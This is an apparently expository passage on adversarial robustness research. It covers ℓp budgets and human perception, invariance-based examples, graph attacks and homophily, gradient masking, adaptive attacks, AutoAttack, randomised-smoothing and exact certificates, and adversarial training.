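On MNIST, an ε of 0.3 lets each pixel change by about 76 steps on the 0–255 scale, enough to turn a black background visibly grey. The argument for such large budgets is that people can still read the digit, which supports the claim that the label stays the same but not that the change is invisible.

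Mądry and colleagues also point out that if the attacker can change every pixel by more than 0.5, any image can become uniformly grey, and no classifier can recover the label. They used this to question an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on ε for any dataset. If two images of different classes differ by at most 2ε in every pixel, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so any label a classifier gives it counts as an error for at least one of them.

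The choice of norm also matters. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for pairs of MNIST images that are close together but show different digits. One pair, a 7 and a 9, had an ℓ2 distance of 3.21. Fading the 7 until black becomes 0.3 and white becomes 0.7 moves it about 8.4 under ℓ2, which is farther from the original than the 9, although it should still be easy to read. Under ℓ∞ the order is right, since the faded 7 is 0.3 away and the 9 is 0.996 away. Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples.

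### What people see within the budget

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that ℓp distance limits fail as a definition of similarity because they exclude some images that look the same as the original and include some that look different.

Slight rotations and shifts show the first problem. If a picture has alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, but a person would hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues give two examples from earlier work in which a small rotation and shift made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both pictures, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values changed, and the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83, about nine times the maximum possible under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

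To test for the second problem, they asked 399 people online to label images, choosing from ten labels for each. Each person saw 25 images of a single kind: unaltered images, images altered to fool only a network, or images altered by a similar amount but meant to mislead people too. For the ℓ0 test, a member of the team edited digits by hand until they looked like other digits, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. For the other two norms, a gradient attack altered images to fool the network, while a second step raised or lowered their score on a standard measure of similarity to the original. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

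| Budget | Data | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The ℓ0 result is the clearest. People were nearly as confident about the edited digits as about the originals (4.19 on a five-point scale, against up to 4.47 for the other groups), so the edits had given the images a new label. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell to about 3, which suggests the images had become hard to recognise rather than clearly showing something else.

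Both CIFAR-10 budgets are also large, at more than three times what 8/255 allows. Sharif and colleagues chose the ℓ2 distance of 6 by experiment because they found no accepted limit. They took the other budget, 0.1, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which had applied it to preprocessed images on a different scale. They accept that smaller budgets might make it impossible to fool people, but warn that such budgets might also rule out attacks on the network. Attacks on CIFAR-10 remain possible at 8/255, where PGD nearly halved the same network's accuracy. The study therefore shows that a norm limit can allow images that mislead people, but it doesn't show that a limit of 8/255 does.

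What people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look for differences. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* found that changes designed to fool networks can also mislead people who see an image only briefly. Sharif and colleagues note that those changes were larger than most attacks use. Still, the result makes human answers a less certain standard, because someone in a hurry may label an image differently from someone with time to study it.

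### Perceptual distances

Replacing the norm with structural similarity (SSIM), a measure designed to match human vision, leaves the same two problems. Sharif and colleagues used SSIM to guide their attacks. Identical images score 1, but the horse and its slightly rotated copy scored only 0.36, while two pictures of different animals scored 0.89. One of the animal pictures and a noisy copy of it scored 0.77, so by SSIM, the different animal was closer to the original than the noisy copy was.

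Combining two measures doesn't necessarily help. If an image must satisfy both a norm limit and an SSIM limit, the rotated horse still fails. If satisfying either one is enough, every misleading image within the norm limit still passes. Sharif and colleagues also consider setting a separate threshold for each image, but this would need either a reliable automatic method or a person to judge every image.

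Another approach is to measure distance inside a neural network. With φ(x) for the network's internal description of an image, the limit becomes

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε

A slight rotation can then count as small even if it changes nearly every pixel. But adversarial examples are evidence against trusting such distances. As *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* observes, if two images look identical to people and a network assigns them to different classes, its internal distances cannot match human perception everywhere. Conversely, an attacker might search for a change that is obvious to people but barely affects φ. Optimising under such a distance is also harder than under an ℓ∞ limit, because clipping each pixel no longer gives the nearest permitted image.

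Sharif and colleagues conclude that researchers should test altered images on people as well as measure them.

### When the correct label changes

Robust accuracy assumes that every image in the perturbation set has the same correct label as the original. If that is false, a model can score well by giving wrong answers. Suppose a model classifies whether a lamp in a picture is on, and the correct answer is "on" when the brightness is above 0.5. With ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a picture's brightness from 0.4 to 0.7. A model that switches its answer at 0.5 is always right but fails the test because its answer changes, while a model that answers "off" up to 0.7 passes despite being wrong above 0.5.

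In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to inputs that led people to choose a different label while the model kept its old one. Some of the models had a certificate, a proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction. For these changed inputs, the proof was valid but guaranteed that the model would keep the wrong label.

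Tramèr and colleagues call these invariance-based adversarial examples, as opposed to the usual kind, in which the model is too sensitive. They report that defences against the usual kind make models less accurate on invariance-based ones. They attribute this to features in standard datasets that predict the label well but are too robust, so a model that relies on them can miss changes that matter to people.

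### Do attackers have to stay within the budget?

Even a perfect measure of visibility would matter only if attackers needed their changes to be invisible. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what limits them and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, altered so that nobody can tell | No convincing example found |
| A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
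| Any input that does not look suspicious | A television advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant |
| Any input with the required content or function | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

They did find attackers who would benefit from less noticeable changes, for example because the attack would work longer before anyone discovered it. But these attackers could still choose a visible change if an invisible one failed. Well over fifty papers on defences nevertheless assumed that the attacker receives a random input and must keep any change to it within an ℓp limit.

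Papers on defences only occasionally mention real-world examples, and the stop sign is perhaps the most common. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could compute a faint pattern for it, but covering the sign with a bag or knocking it over is easier and works on any model. Gilmer and colleagues similarly note that a driver could use a spray that ruins a camera's picture of the number plate. An attacker might even succeed without altering anything, by submitting ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained misclassifies about one unaltered image in eight.

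Raising ε doesn't solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least three steps away from the digit, by any amount. The digits remained readable, but the network misclassified every one. The altered images were so far from the originals under every ℓp norm that a budget large enough to include them would also include images of other digits. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts.

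### The norm limit as a minimal test

A researcher can accept all of this and still use a norm limit as a minimum standard, rather than as a description of real attackers. On this view, a good model should not change its answer because of differences that mean nothing to people. Mądry and colleagues likewise describe resistance to well-defined attacks as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models.

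The limit also makes evaluation easy to automate. Every image close to a labelled one can take the same label, so a computer can test millions of altered images without asking a person about each. According to Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues, ℓp adversarial examples were originally meant as a toy problem that was easy to score in this way, and researchers hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 it did not seem to have done so, because the best defences optimised the ℓp score directly and did not appear to resist other kinds of attack.

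The minimal-test argument is sound when a model fails the test. A model that fails at ε = 1/255 reacts to differences that people cannot use, whether or not an attacker would exploit them. Passing the test reveals much less, as the background attack on MNIST shows. The argument also requires the correct label to stay the same throughout the perturbation set. That is hard to dispute for a one-step change in brightness, but the results of Tramèr and colleagues show that researchers have to check it for larger budgets.

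### Five flips on a node with three links

Small-budget changes are much harder to call imperceptible on graphs. Nettack's rule allows five edge flips on a node with three links, more than enough to disconnect it from all its original neighbours.

Nettack's tests on degrees and features don't prevent this. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) points out that an attacker can replace the links a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b, which leaves every node's degree the same. Repeating this with random pairs of links eventually rewires the whole graph without changing the degree distribution.

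To find out when changes within a budget alter the right answer, Gosch and colleagues generated random graphs using known probabilities. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of a link if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, which gives each node about as many links of each kind as in Cora. Each node's features varied randomly around typical values for its class. They then added a new node and used the known probabilities to calculate its most likely class, which is the best prediction any classifier can make on average.

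In these graphs, each link to a class multiplies the odds that the new node belongs to that class by 0.63/0.15 = 4.2. Suppose a node has three links to class A, and its features alone make A three times as likely as B. The odds in favour of A are then 3 × 4.2³, or about 222 to 1. Each time the attacker adds a link to B or deletes a link to A, these odds are divided by 4.2.

| Flips | Odds of A to B | Most likely class |
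|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222 | A |
| 3 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 0.71 | B |
| 5 | 0.17 | B, with a probability of 85% |

After four flips, a classifier that still answers A is more likely to be wrong than right. (The calculation leaves out missing links, which carry very little information here.)

Gosch and colleagues repeated the test with different budgets and with features of varying usefulness. The next table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class changed when the attacker used the whole budget to add links to the other class. The column headings give the accuracy of the best possible classifier that uses only the features.

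| Budget | Features alone: 59.0% | Features alone: 76.5% | Features alone: 92.6% | Features alone: 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flip | 11.2% | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 flips | 31.2% | 19.8% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 flips | 53.8% | 38.2% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Degree | 60.0% | 49.1% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Degree + 2 | 100% | 92.9% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Under Nettack's rule, the budget was therefore large enough to change the right answer for most nodes, unless the features were so informative that a classifier hardly needed the links. This doesn't mean that most attacks within the budget do so. The same perturbation sets also contained genuine adversarial examples, which changed the model's prediction but not the most likely class.

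These figures depend on treating the most likely class as the correct one. In the random graphs, each node receives its class before its links, so flipping a link afterwards changes only the evidence about the class. In other settings, whether the correct label changes depends on the task. A person who joins a new circle of friends may now belong to a different group. But a fraudulent account is still fraudulent after it buys followers, and a paper keeps its topic when someone adds false citations. For tasks like these, the owner wants a model that ignores the new links, even if another class is more likely given the graph alone.

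### Robustness beyond the right answer

Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its prediction after the most likely class has changed. They compared the number of flips a model withstands with the number it withstands while its prediction is still correct. In graphs where features alone allowed 59.0% accuracy, one attack linked the target to nodes of the other class whose features most resembled its own. A GCN withstands this attack easily. With a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of its measured robustness was over-robustness. When Nettack chose the flips, the share was 11.4%.

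In the extreme case, a network ignores the links altogether, so no flip can change its predictions. It gets a perfect score on an ordinary robustness test, however poor those predictions are. Gosch and colleagues reduced the GCN's over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9%, without lowering accuracy, by combining its output with label propagation, a method that spreads the known labels along the links.

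Correcting for over-robustness did not change how the models ranked under strong attacks, so ordinary comparisons can still be useful. The correction sometimes changed the ranking considerably under weak attacks.

The evidence from real graphs is less direct, because nobody knows the probabilities that produced them. On Cora-ML, a GCN's predictions for nodes with a single link withstood a median of more than ten added links to one wrong class. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but they could not calculate the right answer to check.

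### Homophily as a trace of the attack

Successful attacks on graphs can also leave a pattern that an investigator could look for. Metattack mostly added links between nodes of different classes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain why in *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure*, using a simple classifier whose confidence in a class is the share of a node's neighbours that belong to it. If a node has three neighbours, all in its own class, deleting one link leaves the confidence at 100%, while adding a link to another class lowers it to 75%. If the node has a fourth neighbour from another class, the confidence starts at 75%. Deleting a link to its own class then lowers it to 67%, while adding a second link to another class lowers it to 60%.

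Adding links between classes reduces the graph's homophily, which Liu and colleagues measure as the share of links that join nodes of the same class. If a graph has |E| links and homophily h, adding Δ links between classes changes the homophily to

h·|E| / (|E| + Δ)

They designed an attack that limits this fall in homophily. Its loss penalises the change in homophily, with a weight that grows as the fall approaches a chosen percentage of the original value. The table shows the results for a GCN trained on the altered graph, with a budget of 5% of the links.

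| Limit on the fall in homophily | Cora, homophily | Cora, accuracy | Citeseer, homophily | Citeseer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.744 | 81.7% | 0.587 | 69.9% |
| No limit | 0.702 | 68.7% | 0.549 | 55.7% |
| 4% | 0.712 | 70.8% | 0.560 | 58.0% |
| 1% | 0.727 | 72.9% | 0.569 | 61.4% |

On Cora, the strictest limit reduced the fall in homophily by 60%, but the attack still did about two-thirds of the damage it did without the limit. An attacker can therefore hide much of this particular trace and still do most of the damage.

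The limit is only approximate. A 1% fall on Cora would be 0.007, but the actual fall was 0.017. One likely reason is that the attack must use predicted labels for most nodes, while the table uses the true ones. The homophily values are also inconsistent with the formula above, by which a 5% budget could not lower Cora's homophily below 0.709. The reported value without the limit is 0.702. Comparisons between the rows are probably more reliable than the exact values.

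Homophily for the whole graph is also a poor guide to any one node. An attacker could replace all of a target's neighbours and restore the average by adding links between nodes of the same class elsewhere. An investigator could examine individual links instead. Liu and colleagues mention defences that remove links between nodes with very different features, because attacks tend to add such links. They also mention a 2022 attack by Chen and others that injects new nodes and limits the change in feature-based homophily, which an investigator can calculate without labels.

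## How can one tell whether an attack came close to the worst case?

An attack that finds an adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Certificates, which prove that no change within the budget alters a prediction, give a lower estimate. If an attack breaks 30% of the inputs and certificates cover 50%, robust accuracy lies between 50% and 70%, because nobody knows whether a successful perturbation exists for the remaining 20%.

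The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network certified as robust on 93.32% of the test images at ε = 0.3. Their attacks left an accuracy of 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 images were neither certified nor successfully attacked. On CIFAR-10, however, provable defences could not yet match other defences at large perturbation budgets, and most claims of robustness were supported only by attacks.

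### Gradient masking

A defence can make attacks fail by making the gradient useless to them, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and defensive distillation did it by saturating the softmax. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without proof, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. The paper describes three causes of gradient masking, each of which needs a different attack.

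Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's output but ignore it when computing the gradient. For a pixel of 0.43, this means using the network's gradient at 0.4. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation. Leaving the defence's step out of both calculations worked far worse on one defence and not at all on another.

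Other defences change the image or the network at random, so a single gradient describes only one random version. The attacker can average the gradients of many versions, a method called expectation over transformation. A third group of defences runs a long calculation before classifying the image, and the gradient shrinks or grows at every step. If each of 100 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. When the calculation moves each image to a nearby "natural" one, the attacker can search directly among the images that the calculation leaves unchanged.

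With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%. The two defences without gradient masking both trained on adversarial examples. The defence by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15%. The datasets and budgets differed, so the accuracies of the nine defences are not directly comparable.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

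An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues tested thirteen recent defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one without needing new techniques. A common mistake in the defences' original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

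One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are largest, so the loss is a series of flat steps with sudden jumps between them. The gradient reflects only the step the image is on, not the jumps. A CIFAR-10 network that combined this defence with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 50.0% under PGD at 8/255.

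Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, or two million points per image. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, so the defence had made adversarial training worse. (Their text describes estimating the slope from values of the loss, but the printed formula averages gradients. Either would smooth the jumps.)

Another defence tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and checking how much the logits changed. It reportedly caught 71.4% of them. PGD produces images with unusually high confidence, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produces images unusually close to the boundary, which makes both easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to make the altered image's logits match it. The detector caught 17% of these altered images. When the attack also averaged over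 the noise, the detector caught none, although it still raised false alarms on some ordinary images.

These two attacks have little in common, and neither would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five that should make a researcher suspicious.

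| Result | Why it suggests a weak attack |
|---|---|
| One step finds more errors than many steps | The longer search has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack finds more errors than a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
| Accuracy does not reach zero as ε grows | With no limit, the attacker can replace the image with any other |
| A much larger ε finds few extra errors | The larger budget permits every old perturbation and many new ones |
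| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | A directed search should do better than 100,000 random points |

The third check would have revealed the flaw in the tests of a defence built on generative models, another of the thirteen. Attacks on it did not reduce accuracy to zero on MNIST even with ε = 0.5, which is large enough for an attacker to turn every digit into the same grey square. Tramèr and colleagues found that this classifier also mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered images, at random. At a rate of 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has an even chance of at least one error.

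The original evaluation of k-winners-take-all also ran attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and did not plot accuracy against the budget. Its black-box test used examples transferred from a separately trained copy, and transferred examples often work poorly. The five checks can reveal a bad evaluation, but an attack can pass them all and still miss the worst case.

### AutoAttack

Before 2020, researchers usually chose the attacks, step sizes and number of steps for testing their own defences. Croce and Hein proposed a fixed set of four attacks, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning:

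- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs for 100 steps. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a ratio of logits aims at each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again with nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
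- The gradient-free Square attack makes up to 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The ratio in the second attack protects it from the saturated softmax. In its untargeted form, the loss for a correctly classified image is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 would starve cross-entropy of its gradient, but this loss would still be −0.5. It rises to zero as the second class catches up with the first. The targeted version uses the chosen wrong class in the numerator and a slightly different denominator.

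The table shows the accuracy of five networks under each attack. The first four classify CIFAR-10 images, with an attack budget of about 8/255, and the last is the certified MNIST network.

| Network | Claimed | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
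| Defence with the largest overestimate on CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Network with very large logits | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Certified MNIST network | 96.4% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 96.8% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

The second defence was claimed to be 20 percentage points better than PGD training, but it was 17 points worse when both faced the same attacks. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no errors beyond those the network already made, while the Square attack found most of the additional errors. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 models without random components, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the original paper's accuracy was 0.03 points lower and came from a test with 180 restarts.

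The Square attack also found more errors than any gradient attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks, including one trained by Mądry and colleagues. By the second check above, gradients are somewhat misleading even on networks that have resisted attacks well.

Because AutoAttack uses the same settings for everyone, a reader can compare defences from different papers. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard with more than 120 models. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

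The second figure is necessary because a fixed set of attacks can miss many adversarial examples. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 18.5%, while the adaptive attack reduced it to 0.16%. The two tests may have used different networks, since the claimed accuracies were 52.4% and 50.0%. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test that any new defence should pass.

### Adaptive attacks on graph defences

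Most papers on graph defences made the same mistake. They tested a defence by attacking an ordinary GCN, usually with Nettack or Metattack, and giving the altered graph to the defended model. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorts 49 published defences by how they work and attacks seven of the best known, which were chosen before any experiments began.

One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns. Nettack does badly against it because the simplification removes most of the edges Nettack adds. The adaptive attack weights each possible edge flip by how well it fits those patterns, so it favours flips that will survive the simplification. These were mainly links to nodes with many neighbours. On Cora-ML, flipping 2% of the edges brought accuracy below 24%. The first working version of this attack took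 three days to develop, while the one for another defence, which removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, took half an hour.

The researchers plotted accuracy against the budget. They measured robustness to global attacks as the area under this curve that lay above the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, and robustness to local attacks as the whole area under the curve. By these measures, adaptive attacks reduced robustness by 40% on average. This reduction is relative, so a defence that had seemed to stay 10 points above the edge-free network on average would now stay only 6 points above it. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN that the researchers had tuned with equal care. Two defences kept some advantage in some settings, but less than their papers had claimed.

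Mujkanovic and colleagues also published the altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. If any of these graphs removes a defence's advantage, nobody needs to design a new attack to show that the defence fails. Passing is much weaker evidence that a defence works, since SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the graphs made specifically against it had been left out.

### One edge flip on Cora

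Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, compared seven attacks on individual nodes in 453,461 experiments. They used about 354,500 of these to choose good settings for the models, a step that earlier studies had often skipped. One of the attacks is a simple baseline that picks edges by the degree and features of their nodes, without gradients or a surrogate model. The table shows the share of target nodes in Cora that a model misclassified after one edge flip. GNNGuard is a defence that gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes.

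| Attack | GCN, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD, on a surrogate | 32.1% | 32.8% | 8.1% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.5% | 6.8% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 33.3% | 8.4% |
| Fast gradient attack | 27.9% | 30.0% | 6.7% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 29.3% | 8.4% |
| Simple baseline | 13.2% | 15.5% | 6.3% |

The results of the six published attacks are too close to rank them with confidence. For the GCN, results varied between runs by about 4 to 7 points, if the printed deviations are fractions, as they appear to be. None of the seven attacks is an exhaustive search like the one by Dai and colleagues, so a more damaging flip may exist.

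On some graphs, a single attack can fall far short of the worst case. On Squirrel, a network of web pages in which linked pages mostly belong to different classes, Nettack made a GCN misclassify 1.9% of targets with one flip, compared with 24.9% for the baseline and 69.9% for PR-BCD.

The choice of target nodes also affected earlier results. Many studies chose targets by Nettack's rule, which is based on margins and ignores degrees. Since most nodes in these graphs have few links, the rule selects few well-connected ones. Ngo and colleagues chose 50 targets, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest. Average misclassification rates for the well-connected nodes were only 5% to 28%, even without a defence. Including such nodes lowers an attack's average success rate. For example, if an attack succeeds on 60% of ordinary nodes and 10% of well-connected ones, its average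 would be 60% in a sample with no well-connected nodes and 50% in a sample where they make up a fifth.

Part of this difference comes from the budget. The benchmark allows at most five flips per node, whereas Nettack's original rule allows 102 for a node with a hundred links. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of flips needed to change a node's label is usually proportional to its degree. Well-connected nodes are therefore robust if the attacker can make only a few flips, but much less so if the budget grows with the degree.

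The benchmark's results for defences are harder to interpret, because Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to get around a particular defence. They wanted to model attackers and defenders who don't know each other's methods. GNNGuard did best on the three citation networks, misclassifying an average of 5.0% of targets after one flip in evasion attacks. But it is also one of the seven defences that lost much of their apparent robustness under adaptive attacks in the earlier study. On Chameleon, another web network, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions, because the defence had removed every existing edge.

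### Certificates from random flips

A certificate does not depend on anyone's skill at designing attacks. But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for multimodal systems.

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier because it needs only the classifier's predictions. Wang, Pang and Dong (2023), in *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses*, describe the version for graphs:

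1. Make many noisy copies of the graph. In each copy, keep the status of every pair of nodes (linked or not) with probability β and flip it otherwise.
2. Classify the target node in every copy and take the most common label as the prediction.
3. Use the share of copies with that label to calculate, at a chosen level of confidence, a lower limit p on its true probability.
4. Convert p into the number of flips that cannot change the most common label.

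The last step works because an attacker's flip has only a limited effect on which noisy graphs are likely. Suppose β = 0.9 and the attacker flips one pair. A noisy copy shows that pair's original status with probability 0.9 before the attack and 0.1 after it. If p is 0.95, the worst possibility is that the correct predictions include all the copies with the original status (0.9) and only 0.05 of the remaining 0.1. After the attack, the first group's probability falls to 0.1 and the second group's rises ninefold to 0.45. The correct label therefore has a probability of at least 0.55 and wins the vote, so the node is certified against one flip. For two flips, the same calculation gives only 0.15, so a certificate would require a higher p.

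On a real graph, β = 0.9 is far too low. Flipping a tenth of Cora's 3.7 million pairs of nodes would add about 370,000 false links to a graph with only 5,429 real ones. With β = 0.999, there are still about 3,700 false links, and certifying even one flip requires p to be above 0.9995. To show this with 99.9% confidence, the model must give the same label to all of about 13,800 noisy copies.

The certificate applies only to the vote, so the original network may still change its answer on a single graph. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on a random sample. To certify against poisoning, the defender has to train a separate network on each noisy copy, but can use the same networks for every node.

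Wang and colleagues also show that certificates can help an attacker. Nodes with small certified budgets tend to be easier to attack, so giving them more weight in the loss made existing global attacks stronger.

### Exact verification

Smoothing may fail to certify a robust prediction. An exact verifier can determine whether each prediction is robust, given enough time. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) introduce one called GNNev in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*. It translates the network and the budget into equations and inequalities, then uses a solver to search for a permitted graph on which another class scores at least as high as the predicted one. Any such graph is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists certifies the prediction.

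GNNev first calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a node's margin is the average of its neighbours' values minus 1, and the neighbours have values 1, 3 and 5. The attacker may delete one link or add one to a node with a value of −3. Deleting the 5 lowers the average from 3 to 2, and adding the −3 lowers it to 1.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, so the prediction is robust.

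With several layers, the ranges can include combinations that no single graph produces, because the attacker cannot use the same flip in two places. GNNev first checks only the last layer, letting its inputs take any value within their ranges. If no error is possible even then, it stops. Otherwise it adds the preceding layer and checks again, until it has included the whole network.

Liu and colleagues tested networks with three layers and allowed 300 seconds per prediction. With up to two deleted edges, GNNev finished every case within 40 seconds on Cora and 120 seconds on Citeseer. However, this test ruled out only one wrong class for each node. GNNev also found practical weaknesses in a fraud detector for Amazon accounts. For one type of network, changing only the recorded length of the username, within a range of 1 to 10, altered the prediction for 29.1% of the accounts tested.

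The running time grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may change. Deletions are manageable because a node in a citation network has few links. For additions, Liu and colleagues gave GNNev only a sample of the missing links, so an attacker may still be able to change a certified node's prediction by adding a link outside the sample. This gap is serious because some attacks, such as Metattack, mostly add edges.

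## How much does training against bounded attacks help?

Adversarial training means attacking a network throughout its training and teaching it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, with the attack on a single input nested inside the training problem:

minimise E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ] over θ

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and E for the average over the inputs and labels the network might meet. If the result is close to zero, almost no input has a permitted perturbation that causes an error. The idea of choosing the option with the best worst case is much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to work by the statistician Abraham Wald from 1939 onwards. Their training loop runs as follows:

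1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Training on CIFAR-10 used seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, so each weight update took eight gradient computations instead of one. The attack used only one random start per image in each batch, because the image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

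### The gradient at the worst perturbation

Step 3 holds δ fixed, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this. For example, suppose the loss is wδ − δ²/2 for a single weight w. The attacker's best choice is δ = w, which makes the loss w²/2, with a slope of w. Holding δ at its best value and differentiating only with respect to w gives a slope of δ, which is also w. The change in δ doesn't affect the slope because the loss is flat in δ at its maximum.

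The theorem requires a loss whose gradient varies continuously with the weights. Neural networks break this condition because units that replace negative numbers with zero have a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. The theorem also requires the true worst perturbation, but PGD finds only a local maximum. The update then lowers the worst loss in a region around that perturbation, but a perturbation elsewhere may still cause a higher loss.

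A third condition is that only one perturbation is worst. The paper wrongly states, as a corollary, that any worst perturbation gives a useful direction even when several are tied. If two perturbations have losses of 1 + w and 1 − w, they tie at w = 0. Using the gradient of the first to reduce its loss means lowering w, which raises the second loss above 1. The proof shows only that a step in the opposite direction would increase the worst loss. Exact ties may be rare, but the experiment with 100,000 random starts found many separate maxima with similar losses, so an update that lowers the loss at one could raise it at another. In practice, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

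### Why one-step training failed

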